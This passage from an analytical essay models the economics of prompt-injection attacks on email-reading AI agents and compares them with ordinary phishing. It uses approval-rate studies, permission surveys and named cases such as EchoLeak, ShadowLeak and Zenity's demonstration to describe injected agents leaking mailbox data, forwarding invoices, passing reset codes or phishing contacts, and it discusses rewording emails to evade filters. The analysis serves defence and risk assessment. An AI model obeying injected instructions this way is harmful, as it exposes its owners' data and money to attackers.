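Attempts on different people's agents also tend to succeed or fail together if many of the agents use the same model with similar settings. One text sent to 1,000 such agents might work on most of them or on none. A 1 percent success rate still means ten successes on average, but few actual campaigns may come close to that number. An attacker who can test texts beforehand can also discard the ones that fail before sending anything to a victim.

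### How often people approve a dangerous action

An approval prompt means the attacker must again get past a human decision, much like the click in ordinary phishing. The best measurements of how people answer these prompts come from coding. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 percent of requests to run a command. Most of these commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

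To find out how people respond to unsafe commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6 percent) rejected the command. Auto mode's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed.

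The testers also seem to have paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. They rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them. A plan may be easier to judge than a command, and people may reject it because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they are better at noticing danger.

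These results favour a product that Anthropic wanted to make the default, and the testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects. People might look harder at a request to send their own company's files to a stranger. An email agent may also ask for approval less often than a coding agent, which would leave its user less fatigued. But the dangerous commands in the study weren't disguised as harmless, while an attacker can choose a plausible recipient and reason for the email.

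If people approved injected actions as often as they approved these commands, an approval prompt would reduce an injection success rate of 1 percent only to 0.86 percent. An automated check that blocked 89 percent of injected actions would reduce it to 0.11 percent. The 86 percent approval rate is far above the 10.4 percent click-through rate for AI-personalised emails at Braunschweig. The two settings differ a great deal, but a gap in this direction is plausible because an approval prompt comes from software that the user chose and has already approved many times, whereas a phishing email comes from a stranger.

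Automated checks make mistakes too, especially against attacks designed to defeat them. In a two-week pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic's check missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many more actions will then depend on the check instead of a person's answer.

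OpenAI also gives its agents a confirmation policy, which tells them when to stop and ask the user. It tested the policy in simulated workplaces that included email, where ambiguous requests and confusing permissions made mistakes likely. The tests measured some of the actions an email attacker would want, though they were not injection tests. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent, and its rate of leaking data fell from 14.1 to 8.8 percent. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8 to 4.3 percent, but its rate of leaking data hardly changed, at 4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it.

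A policy that tells the model to ask for confirmation works only if the model identifies when to ask. An injection that makes the model treat a request as routine may also make it skip the confirmation. Separate software that asks for confirmation before the agent sends any email doesn't have this weakness, though the person asked may still approve.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Removing a permission protects against an attack even when the model follows the injected instructions and no one is watching. An agent with no tool for sending email can't send one, however many times the attacker tries. OpenAI argues that developers can't rely only on filtering what an agent reads, and should limit the damage a successful manipulation can do. The limit has to cover every channel through which data can leave, including web addresses and images.

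Nylas estimates that an agent restricted to writing drafts can't do about a fifth of useful email-agent work. That fifth includes much of the work people run unattended agents to do. A customer who writes at midnight will get no answer until someone sends the draft in the morning. A person who has to read hundreds of drafts may also approve them as readily as the testers approved commands.

Narrower restrictions let the agent do more of its work but leave gaps. A company might let its agent send email only to colleagues, which would stop it from forwarding files to an outsider but also from answering customers. Letting it reply only to the sender wouldn't protect the company's data, because the attacker is the sender. The company could keep the agent from accessing confidential records while it handles mail from strangers. That would block the kind of theft Zenity demonstrated, but the agent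 could no longer look up a customer's order.

Someone also has to maintain the restrictions. In coding, the equivalent restriction is a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps an agent's tools from doing damage. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because developers have to configure each new capability separately. Many users loosen the limits instead. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

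Users can also narrow the task. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises them to give agents explicit instructions and avoid broad ones, such as telling an agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed. If an agent is told only to label invoices and draft replies, a stranger's request is less likely to look like part of the task. However, the model still has to weigh that instruction against the text of the email, so a narrow task makes it less likely to follow such a request but doesn't remove its ability to act.

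## The attacker's return per message when the reader is an agent

When an agent reads the mail, nobody has to click a link or type in a password, so the click rate and submission rate drop out of the formula for the attacker's return. Three other terms take their place:

return per message = delivered share × agent share × injection success rate × permission share × cash-out rate × value − cost

The agent share is the fraction of targeted inboxes in which an inbox-triggered agent reads incoming mail. The permission share is the fraction of those agents that can do something useful to the attacker without asking for approval. The injection success rate here covers only agents that have the tools to carry out the attack, so the formula doesn't count missing permissions twice.

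### Five compromises against 200

In the illustrative phishing campaign, the attacker sent 1,000,000 messages, of which 100,000 reached an inbox, and obtained 200 passwords. Suppose the attacker instead sends an injected email to the same addresses, and agents read the mail in 2 percent of the 100,000 inboxes. If 1 percent of those 2,000 agents would obey the email, and a quarter of the ones that obey have a useful permission, the attacker compromises five agents.

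| | Person reads the email | Agent reads the email |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Next stage | 1,000 people click | 2,000 agents read it |
| Stage after that | 200 type in a password | 20 agents obey |
| Useful permission | | 5 agents |
| Compromises | 200 | 5 |
| Income, at 5% cashed out for $500 each | $5,000 | $125 |
| Sending | $60 | $60 |
| Follow-up, at $20 per compromise | $4,000 | $100 |
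| Profit | $940 | −$35 |

On these assumptions, the injection brings in a fortieth of the income of the ordinary phishing email and loses money. Not needing a click helps the attacker, since the email reaches twice as many agents as there were people who clicked. But a fifth of the people who clicked gave up a password, whereas only one agent in 400 both obeys the injected instructions and can do anything useful to the attacker.

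### The break-even line

Injection yields as many compromises as the phishing campaign when agent share × success rate × permission share equals 0.2 percent, the share of delivered phishing messages that produced a password. With the permission share still at 25 percent, an agent share of 20 percent and a success rate of 4 percent would reach that figure. Either method would then give the attacker 200 compromises, and the same income if each compromise were worth the same.

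The table gives the success rate an attacker would need at other agent shares. The 4 and 50 percent columns roughly match survey answers about what companies let their agents do.

| Agent share | 4% have permission | 25% have permission | 50% have permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Impossible | 40% | 20% |
| 5% | 100% | 16% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% | 8% | 4% |
| 20% | 25% | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
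| 100% | 5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Doubling any one of the three terms doubles the number of compromises, but some have more room to grow than others. Giving every agent a useful permission would raise the number from 5 to 20. Putting an agent in every inbox would instead raise it to 250, and an email that every agent obeyed would raise it to 500. The success rate therefore has the most room to rise, though it is also the term developers are working hardest to reduce.

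The attacker could profit well before reaching this line. Each compromise brings in $25 on average and costs $20 to follow up, which leaves $5, so 12 compromises cover the cost of sending. With a 2 percent agent share and a 25 percent permission share, the attacker breaks even at a success rate of 2.4 percent.

The success rate an injection needs also depends on how often people click and give up their passwords. In the Braunschweig test, 3.9 percent of people clicked on a generic email. If a fifth of them gave up a password, the phishing campaign would yield 780 compromises, and an injection would need a success rate of 15.6 percent at a 20 percent agent share. A filter that recognises injections more easily than ordinary phishing would raise that rate further, because it would let fewer of the injected emails through.

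By keeping phishing emails from human readers, agents could also lower the success rate an injection needs to match phishing. In *Blame My AI Agent* (2026), the technology writer M. G. Siegler says he has largely stopped checking his inbox and relies on agents to tell him what needs a reply. He finds them very good at cutting out spam. If nobody with an agent saw a phishing email, a 20 percent agent share would reduce the phishing campaign to 160 compromises, and an injection could match it with a success rate of 3.2 percent instead of 4. At a 50 percent share, the required rate would halve, from 1.6 to 0.8 percent. The required rate could instead rise if agents mistook phishing emails for urgent ones and put them at the top of their owners' lists.

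### How many inboxes have an agent

No survey seems to have measured how many people have an agent that acts on their incoming mail. The closest ones cover the use of agents in general, which gives a rough upper limit on that number.

Ipsos (2026) surveyed a representative panel of 2,021 American adults in March 2026. About half had used an AI service in the past week. Of these, 27 percent had at some point used AI inside another app, such as Gemini in Gmail, but only 9 percent had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously. Those groups make up about 14 percent and 4 to 5 percent of all adults, leaving out anyone who had used such systems but no AI that week. Counting everyone with an AI assistant in their email would therefore greatly overstate the share who use agents. Even the smaller group includes people who tried an agent once or used one only for coding or shopping.

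Other surveys report higher figures but use weaker methods. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 8 percent of 7,675 American adults said they currently used agentic AI. The PR firm that published this result sells help with appearing in AI answers, did not disclose how the survey defined an agent, and gave the figure as 7 percent in another document. AI Magazine (2026) reports a survey by the accounting firm EY in which 16 percent of respondents worldwide used AI that acts without human intervention, a description so broad that many people might include a spam filter or a thermostat.

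All of these surveys predate the products most likely to raise the agent share. Meta launched Muse, an agent that handles email and shopping, in the US in September 2026. OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December and has enabled them by default for large organisations, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. But default access only lets each member create a dot, which can't read mail until someone connects a mailbox. In the Ipsos survey, only 7 percent of adults had a paid ChatGPT subscription, either their own or through an employer or school.

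Company figures have a similar problem because they count organisations rather than the mailboxes that agents read. Robb cites Microsoft's count of almost 250,000 organisations that use agents from Copilot Studio, including 90 percent of the Fortune 500. A company with 50,000 mailboxes counts as one of these even if its only agent doesn't handle email. Spataro (2026) writes in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that Microsoft's newer Autopilot had only begun to reach early-access customers in mid-November.

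Businesses seem to be using agents more where strangers write to them than where they handle money. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* summarises a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people from May and June 2026. Nine percent said their organisation was scaling up agents in service operations, compared with 5 percent in strategy and corporate finance. Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent said they were scaling up agents in at least one function, compared with 22 percent at smaller ones. These figures are also shares of respondents, and give little indication of how many mailboxes each agent reads.

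Most workers have not handed whole tasks to AI. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,106 employed Americans about ten kinds of work. AI did most or all of the task for 10 percent of those who design software and for fewer than 7 percent in every other category, including reading work documents, which is probably the closest to reading email.

A 2 percent agent share therefore looks like a fair guess for ordinary inboxes in late 2026, though the true figure could easily be half or double that. According to Spataro, 90 billion emails are added to Microsoft 365 each week, so 2 percent would still be 1.8 billion.

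The average may also matter less if attackers can tell which addresses have agents. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses so that people can copy them into a conversation (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). The agent share among these addresses would be 100 percent. If strangers could write to them and recognise them by their format, an attacker would no longer need to email 50 inboxes to reach one agent. Customer-service addresses might offer a similar shortcut, since companies publish them and some have agents behind them.

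### What agents can do without asking

An agent may read every email without having any permission an attacker could use. Siegler has tried three agents on his inbox, Muse, dots and Anthropic's Duet, and all of them summarise his mail each morning. He rejects every reply they draft because he wants to know what they are telling people in his name. His inbox counts towards the agent share, but an attacker who needed an email sent would still need his approval.

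According to PPC Land, Nylas surveyed 1,026 developers, managers and other technology staff in December 2025. Only 4 percent said their companies let agents act without any approval, while 38.1 percent required approval for every action. Another 52.6 percent let agents take some actions automatically and required approval for others, so whether a phishing email could get those agents to act without approval depends on which actions are automatic. When asked about specific actions, 49.1 percent said they would trust an agent to email customers without approval, and 29.9 percent would trust it to change system settings.

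The 49.1 percent figure is more worrying for email attacks, because the agent in Zenity's demonstration needed little more than permission to look up records and reply. But Nylas sells tools for building such agents, and most of the people it surveyed work on them. Respondents also said what they would trust an agent to do, which may differ from what their companies have allowed. Business leaders were more cautious in an earlier survey, in which 43 percent of 603 leaders trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks (Fortune, 2025).

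Consumer agents tend to need the user's approval before spending money. Dots can sign in to websites using a password manager, but users must approve purchases, according to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users choose what a dot may do on its own, so the share of dots allowed to act without approval will depend on those choices. Muse can send email and make payments through other apps, as Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026) reports. It acts once the user has authorised the job, and a second agent, Sentinel, watches for actions the user hasn't approved, according to Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*. One in ten consumers trust agents to complete transactions without their approval, according to Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI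 agent*.

Reading is much less restricted. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) warns that agents often act with their users' permissions, and an agent that can search everything its owner can search may find a lot of data to leak. The permission share could be well above 25 percent if the attacker needs only data and the agent has some way to send it out, but it is probably far below that if the attacker needs a payment.

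### The formula with measured rates

With the better evidence, the formula gives a very wide range of results. In the table, the agent shares and the 25 percent permission share are guesses. The other permission shares come from the Nylas survey, and the success rates come from tests of injected content.

| Assumptions | Agent share | Success rate | Permission share | Compromises per 100,000 delivered |
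|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defended agents, few permissions | 1% | 0.018% | 4% | 0.007 |
| Current models, mixed permissions | 2% | 0.21% | 25% | 1 |
| Weaker agents, broad permissions | 5% | 22.8% | 50% | 570 |

The first row could overstate the attacker's return, because its success rate is the upper limit from OpenAI's test of dots, in which every attack failed. The third row shows a better return than the phishing campaign, but its success rate comes from replaying the contest emails against GPT-5, which is now an old model.

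Between the first row and the third, the agent share changes by a factor of five, the permission share by about 12 and the success rate by more than 1,200. Better surveys of how many people use agents would therefore do little to establish whether these attacks are profitable. The attacker needs to know which models the agents use and how well a particular text works on them.

### What a compromised agent is worth

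The calculation so far has used an average value of $25 per compromise, the same as for a stolen password. To match the phishing campaign's income with only five compromises, the attacker would need to make $1,000 from each. No good figures exist for what criminals could earn from a compromised agent, but the agent's permissions limit what they could do with it.

| What the agent does | Permission needed | How the attacker makes money | Money mule needed? |
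|---|---|---|---|
| Sends out the contents of the mailbox | Read mail, plus any channel out | Sells the data or blackmails the owner | No |
| Passes on a password-reset code | Read and send mail promptly | Takes over another account | Yes, to empty a bank account |
| Forwards invoices | Read and forward mail | Asks the customer to pay into a different account | Yes |
| Makes a payment | Pay or buy | Receives a transfer or gift cards | Yes for a transfer, no for gift cards |
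| Writes to the owner's contacts | Send mail | Phishes people who trust the owner | Depends on what they give up |

A shortage of money mules would limit income from the methods that need them, however many agents the attacker compromised. Blackmail doesn't need mules because the victim pays the attacker directly, and can pay in a currency such as Bitcoin, where no bank can reverse the payment.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models could find the valuable parts of a mailbox. They used a public collection of half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and nearly a third of its results were false alarms. A language model found over 600, and fewer than one in 20 of its results were false alarms. The conventional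 scan cost $1.50 and the model cost $60 to $100, or about 40 to 67 cents per employee. Carlini and colleagues caution that people emailed passwords much more often in Enron's day.

Models can also find secrets that no scanner could recognise. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. It correctly inferred that one married employee was having an affair with a colleague from the way he wrote to her and to his wife. A criminal could use such a discovery for blackmail and set the demand based on what else the mailbox revealed about the victim.

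This search cost several thousand dollars for the whole collection. If the total was $3,000, the search cost $20 per employee, the same as the labour in the illustrative campaign. With one promising victim in 150, Herley's rule for choosing targets implies that the blackmail would have to bring in almost $3,000 to be worthwhile. But the price of a given level of model ability has been falling fast. GPT-4o mini was better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords and more than 100 times cheaper. If the cost of the blackmail search fell by a similar amount, the blackmail would have to bring in only about $30.

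Cheaper searching also helps ordinary phishers. If following up a compromise cost 50 cents instead of $20, the injection campaign would go from a loss of $35 to a profit of $62.50, while the phishing campaign's profit would rise from $940 to $4,840. The phisher gains more because they have 200 accounts to search. Carlini and colleagues also assumed that the attacker already controlled the victim's computer and could copy everything on it. An injected agent may expose much less, such as a few documents or as many records as fit in one reply.

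The injection has one cost advantage over a stolen password, which is that the victim or the victim's employer pays for the search through the mailbox. The victim's agent is a language model with access to the mailbox, so the attacker can have it look for the valuable material. EchoLeak's instructions, for example, asked Copilot for the most sensitive information it had.

Password-reset codes give the attacker access to a second account, but they usually expire within minutes. An agent that acts when mail arrives could send the attacker a code in time, but one that prepares a daily briefing probably couldn't. For bank accounts, the attacker would still face the obstacles that Florêncio and Herley described.

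Payments are the most direct source of income and the best protected. Carlini and colleagues had a model operate the website of a large international bank through code injected into the page, and told it to wire $500. The model completed the form with 11 clicks and seven text entries, at a cost of about $3. The transfer would have failed on the real site because the bank asks the customer for a second confirmation before paying anyone new. Gift cards would avoid both the bank's check and the need for a money mule, though the thief would have to sell or spend them. Robb suggests that an agent might buy $2,000 of gift cards for a stranger without question, whereas a person would become suspicious. An agent that asks its user before every purchase is less likely to do this.

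An attacker who compromises an agent can use it to phish the owner's contacts and take over more accounts. If the agent sends 100 contacts a personalised phishing email, 10.4 percent click, as in Braunschweig's test of AI-personalised email, and a fifth of those give up a password, the attacker gains about two more accounts. The true number could be higher, because people may well trust a known sender more than the Braunschweig staff trusted a stranger. However, Carlini and colleagues point out that a suspicious contact may alert the owner and end the attack. They expect models to reduce this risk by choosing likely victims and imitating the owner's style, but did not test this. This step also relies on people clicking, as ordinary phishing does, although the email is more convincing.

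### Why the average can mislead

Copies of the same product tend to obey or ignore a given email together, so the yield can vary widely between campaigns even if the average is five compromises. If each of the 2,000 agents responded independently, about 98 percent of campaigns would produce between one and ten compromises.

In the extreme case, all 2,000 agents are identical except for their permissions, so a given text either works on all of them, with a 1 percent chance, or on none. On average, 99 campaigns out of 100 would produce nothing and one would produce 500 compromises, which is still an average of five per campaign. An attacker who ran 100 campaigns with a fresh text each time would spend $6,000 on sending and have a 37 percent chance of never succeeding. If four unrelated products shared the market equally, successful campaigns would be about four times as frequent, and each would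 produce a quarter as many compromises.

Real agents lie somewhere in between, since their settings, mailbox contents and memories of their owners differ. Nobody seems to have measured how similarly they respond to the same attack. Some inboxes also have more than one agent. Siegler's three come from different companies, so an attacker who emails him gets three fairly independent chances. If the attack has a 1 percent chance of working on each agent, it has a nearly 3 percent chance of working on at least one.

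Attackers who can test texts on their own copy of the product avoid most of the failed campaigns. The 1 percent chance then affects how long they take to prepare, but hardly affects how many victims obey. In the extreme case, a single campaign would yield 500 compromises and $12,500, compared with $5,000 for the phishing campaign, with the agent share still at 2 percent.

When the reader is an agent, the attacker's income is better described by the simple model that Carlini and colleagues use for software flaws, in which an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. Developing an attack costs about the same whether a product has 1,000 users or a million, so attackers have concentrated on popular products, although these are usually the best defended. An injection that works on a popular email agent would be valuable for the same reason.

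Agents that companies build for themselves are less alike. Each has its own instructions and tools, so a message that works on one may fail on the next, and an outsider has no copy to test it on. Carlini and colleagues expect models to make small targets like these worth attacking by reducing the cost of finding weaknesses. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each, for $270 in total. It flagged 54 possible flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The researchers judged this approach too expensive to be profitable in 2025, but models have since become much more capable.

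The developer of a hosted agent can fix a weakness in every copy at once. An attack email sent to thousands of inboxes is likely to reach someone who reports it, so the attacker may have only hours to exploit the weakness before the developer does so. That would seriously limit ordinary phishing, since only about a tenth of the people who visited the Storm sites clicked straight away. But inbox-triggered agents start on an email when it arrives, so the attack could do most of its damage before the first report.

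## The case for sending injections to everyone, premise by premise

An attacker with a working injection can pick a few victims carefully or send the text to every address on a list. The argument for sending it to everyone has five premises:

1. Another message costs almost nothing.
2. Agents read whatever arrives, so the message needs no persuasive story.
3. Recipients who have no agent, or whose agent ignores the text, cost nothing, because failed injections are silent and software can follow up the successes.
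4. One text works across many products.
5. The campaign runs long enough to pay before anyone detects and stops it.

Miessler's *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026) describes an attack of this kind. A criminal group or a government spends months collecting email addresses and other places where an AI might read a stranger's text. It waits until enough owners have connected agents, then sends injections that work on the leading models to all of them. Each compromised agent sends out its owner's data and passes the message on to the owner's contacts.

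### The price of reaching an agent

Sending is nearly free, at about $60 per million emails, but the attacker earns money only from agents that the emails reach. In the illustrative campaign, filters let 10 percent of a million emails through and 2 percent of those inboxes had an agent, so the emails reached 2,000 agents at 3 cents each. If every provider filtered as strictly as Gmail filtered Storm's pharmacy spam, 68 of the million emails would arrive and only one or two would reach an agent, at about $44 each. Since one agent in 400 obeys the injection and has a permission useful to the attacker, each compromise would then cost more than $17,000 instead of $12.

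Sending everyone the same text also makes filtering easier, because a large provider sees thousands of copies. To get around this, the attacker could have a language model rewrite each email. Personalisation cost three cents an email in the Braunschweig test. At that rate, a million versions would cost $30,000, or 500 times the price of sending them. Rewording without researching the recipient should be much cheaper, but some of the new versions may no longer work on the agents. The premise therefore holds for sending the emails but is much weaker for getting them delivered.

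### What an agent finds convincing

An inbox-triggered agent that accepts mail from anyone reads whatever arrives. EchoLeak's discoverers had to write a long email covering many workplace subjects so that Copilot would retrieve it. An attacker doesn't need to do this when the agent starts on every new message.

Agents often don't obey the injected instructions they read, though. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests, injections hidden in content succeeded between 2.94 and 3.77 percent of the time on the three GPT-5.6 models, TechRepublic reports. Successful injections often use a cover story. Many of the winning emails in the LLMail-Inject contest looked like ordinary work mail, and Varonis got credentials out of an OpenClaw agent by posing as a colleague. Lang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that OpenAI now sees injection as similar to social engineering,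 in which outsiders manipulate employees, and no longer treats it as simply a problem of filtering input.

A defender of the premise could reply that a story for an agent can be much duller than one for a person, because it doesn't have to frighten or tempt anyone. One story may also suit thousands of agents that do the same job. For example, a customer asking about an order is plausible to almost any customer-service agent. But a request for credentials is more plausible from a named colleague, and an attacker emailing a million strangers doesn't know who each recipient's colleagues are. Finding out would bring back the cost of personalisation. So an untargeted campaign still needs a story, and it can use only stories that require no knowledge of the recipient.

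### Whether failures are free

Under Herley's model, the third premise is the most important of the five, because attacking everyone is profitable at any density of viable victims only if failures cost nothing. The illustrative injection campaign compromised five agents per 100,000 delivered emails, and each compromise earned $5 after follow-up. At that density, the attacker loses money if each failure costs more than 0.025 cents. Sending alone cost more than twice that per delivered email, so the campaign lost money.

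For fraud against people, the larger cost is labour. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that scammers already get enough replies and are limited by the work of talking each person into paying. Herley used this limit to explain the absurd Nigerian story. A language model can carry on the conversation instead, so one scammer with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of scams at once. The scammer could then use a subtler story that attracts many more people, including some who would eventually back out.

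Schneier and Raghavan gave no figures for what such conversations would cost or earn, but the logic follows from Herley's formula. Injection goes further by removing the conversation, so the attacker only has to search what the agent has sent and turn it into money. Models can do the searching cheaply, but ordinary phishers can use them too, so this gives attackers little reason to switch to targeting agents. Attackers would also still need to find money mules.

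The claim that failures are silent is harder to defend. OpenAI's dots commonly told their users when they withheld a risky action. Microsoft's protection for agents running on a user's own computer inspects prompts and tool use, and notifies the user when it blocks an injection. Above all, an untargeted campaign reaches far more people than agents. Of the 100,000 delivered emails in the example, 98,000 went to inboxes without an agent. If only one in 1,000 of those recipients reported the email, the mail provider would receive 98 copies of the attack, including the hidden text.

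The attacker can reduce this risk by making the visible part of the email too boring to report. Defenders can respond with decoy inboxes, whose agents appear to obey and return worthless data. If each follow-up cost $20, twenty decoys would waste $400 of the attacker's money. At 50 cents each, they would waste only $10, so decoys deter attackers less when follow-up is cheap. Decoys would still give defenders the text of the injection. A failed injection may therefore take the attacker no labour but still carry a small chance of ending the whole campaign.

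### One text, many products

Attacks from the LLMail-Inject contest worked when replayed on several models the contestants had never targeted, which is good evidence that a deception can carry over from one model to another. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) passed an attack between three open-source agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its files, tools and messages) without adapting it to each one. They withheld the frameworks' names while the maintainers worked on fixes, and left detailed success rates for a later version of the paper.

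Other results suggest that the underlying weakness affects more agents than any one injection text can exploit. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on OpenClaw running on five models and found sharp differences between them. The attack was about as effective on a second framework, Hermes Agent, but only after the researchers adapted it.

An injection also needs a way to send data to the attacker. EchoLeak used a Microsoft Teams service, ShadowLeak used ChatGPT's ability to open web addresses, and Zenity's attack used an email reply. An instruction written for one of these routes would fail on a product that lacks it. The attacker could include separate instructions for each product, but that would make the email longer and probably easier to detect.

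An ordinary request to forward a file avoids this problem, because the agent can work out which tool to use. The attacker also doesn't need every product to be vulnerable, since a text that works on one popular product could pay for the whole campaign. The agent share must then count only that product's users.

### Stopping the email before the agent reads it

Filters can end an untargeted campaign without any change to the agents. Microsoft's prompt injection protection checks emails before they reach the inbox. According to O365Reports' *Detect and Block AI Prompt Injection Attacks in Emails with Microsoft Defender* (2026), it decodes disguised text, then examines the subject, the body, text hidden by formatting, and quoted or forwarded passages. It classifies each email using a language model and the signals Microsoft already uses to detect spam and phishing. If it identifies an injection,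 it quarantines the email, so neither the recipient nor an agent receives it. By default, Microsoft deletes quarantined emails after 15 days.

Microsoft (2026) has postponed general release from early September to early October. The protection is on by default for organisations with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5, which many large companies have. It doesn't cover organisations on cheaper plans or anyone who uses another provider.

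Microsoft automatically quarantines only the cases in which it has high confidence. It has good reason to be cautious, because wrongly stopping even one in a million of the 90 billion emails added to Microsoft 365 each week would block 90,000 legitimate emails. But this caution lets some attacks through, and Microsoft's notice doesn't include a detection rate. The filter may detect text addressed to an AI nearly as well as the language-model judge in the LLMail-Inject contest, which missed very few attacks. However, a request that looks like a colleague's contains much less for the filter to detect.

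The filter also doesn't make files, Teams messages or web pages safe, as Collab365's *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them* points out. Office 365 IT Pros identifies another gap: an organisation may not have bought the required licence for its shared mailboxes. These often receive mail from outside, and Copilot can read them on behalf of anyone with access. A separate Microsoft rule can stop Copilot from using external email at all. It works without Plan 2 and applies to messages that have already arrived, but Copilot then can't help anyone answer a customer.

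### Repairing every customer at once

Updating software is easier than changing how people respond to phishing. Phishing training barely changed employees' failure rate in the study by Ho and colleagues. OpenAI, by contrast, shipped a retrained model with stronger safeguards around it after automated testing found a new class of injections against the agent in its Atlas browser, CyberScoop reports. A change like this protects every user of a hosted product, including those who have never heard of prompt injection.

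The average phishing attack lasted 21 hours, while the fixes for ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and Zenity's attack each took roughly seven to 12 weeks. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), by Håkon Måløy, describes a self-spreading attack through Word and Copilot. Måløy twice extended the 90-day disclosure period for that attack, to 144 days in total. An untargeted campaign could be over long before the flaw it exploits is fixed.

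These delays probably overstate how long a live campaign would have. The researchers had reported the flaws privately, and the developers had no wave of victims to deal with. During an attack, a developer could turn off a forwarding tool within hours and find a better fix later. Agents would already have read many of the emails by then, since they start work when a message arrives, but the theft itself often takes longer. In the study by Oest and colleagues, fraud occurred an average of five days after the victim visited a phishing page. Miessler expects people to notice a mass theft of data within hours and then start replacing their passwords. A campaign that steals passwords makes money only if the passwords still work when the attacker uses them to commit fraud.

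Repairs are often incomplete. ZombieAgent bypassed the restriction OpenAI introduced after ShadowLeak, and eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* relays the researchers' warning that the underlying risk remains. A vendor's fixes also do little for agents that people run themselves, such as OpenClaw, which has more than 40,000 active installations according to Zhang and colleagues. They found that its built-in sandbox stopped their attack completely, but the controls that would have broken the chain of infection were off in every public configuration they examined. Such agents may stay vulnerable for a long time, but an attacker emailing people at random would rarely reach one.

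### What volume gives away

An attacker who sends an injection to a million inboxes could expose a method that would have earned more if used on a few chosen victims. Suppose the attacker has tested an injection that compromises 500 agents per million emails sent, the most favourable case in the earlier calculation. If follow-up costs $20 per compromise, the attacker makes a profit of $2,440 on those million emails. Suppose the attacker could instead earn $50,000 by using the same method quietly for several months, and each delivered email has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a repair.

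After 10,000 delivered emails, the attacker has earned $244, but the chance of a repair has reached 63 percent, an expected loss of about $31,600 in future income. Sending a moderate number can therefore be expected to lose far more than it earns. But the attacker can lose the method only once, so further emails after that risk nothing. About 20 million emails would earn the full $50,000 if agents read them before the repair. If follow-up costs 50 cents, four million would be enough. An attacker in this position should either send very few emails or send as many as possible at once.

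The $50,000 figure is invented. The choice depends on how hard the method would be to replace. Miessler reports a dispute over whether injection texts deserve the same secrecy as zero-days, which are software flaws the developer doesn't yet know about, and argues that they don't. New wording may indeed be getting easier to produce. A criminal with a tool like OpenAI's GPT-Red would have little reason to save any one text.

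A route for getting data out, such as the one EchoLeak used, can be much harder to replace than the wording of an email. Closing that route would end the attack however the attacker worded the email. So attackers have good reason to save a method like EchoLeak for chosen targets, and much less reason to hold back a simple request that an agent forward something.

### One email for the person and the agent

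An attacker who already sends phishing emails could add hidden instructions for any agent that reads them. In the illustrative campaign, sending the injection alone lost $35. Adding it to the phishing email has no extra sending cost and brings in $25 after follow-up costs, raising the phisher's profit from $940 to $965.

That small gain disappears if the hidden text causes filters to catch one in 40 of the emails that would otherwise have arrived, and filters like Microsoft's look for this kind of text. Adding an injection to a phishing email makes more sense as agents become more common or more likely to follow injected instructions. If the injection produced as many compromises as the phishing did, the attacker could lose almost half of the deliveries and still get more compromises than from phishing alone.

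The hidden text could instead deceive the person. O365Reports warns that an injection could make an assistant describe a phishing email as safe. This could be very persuasive, but if 2 percent of the 100,000 recipients use agents, it would affect only 2,000 people. At the assumed rates, those people would give up four passwords even without the injection. Even if every agent called the email safe and this tripled the number, the attacker would gain only eight more.

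### Messages that spread themselves

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one victim to the next. If an injected email could do the same, the attacker would need to reach only a few agents, and the victims' accounts would send the rest of the emails. Those later copies would also come from people the recipients know.

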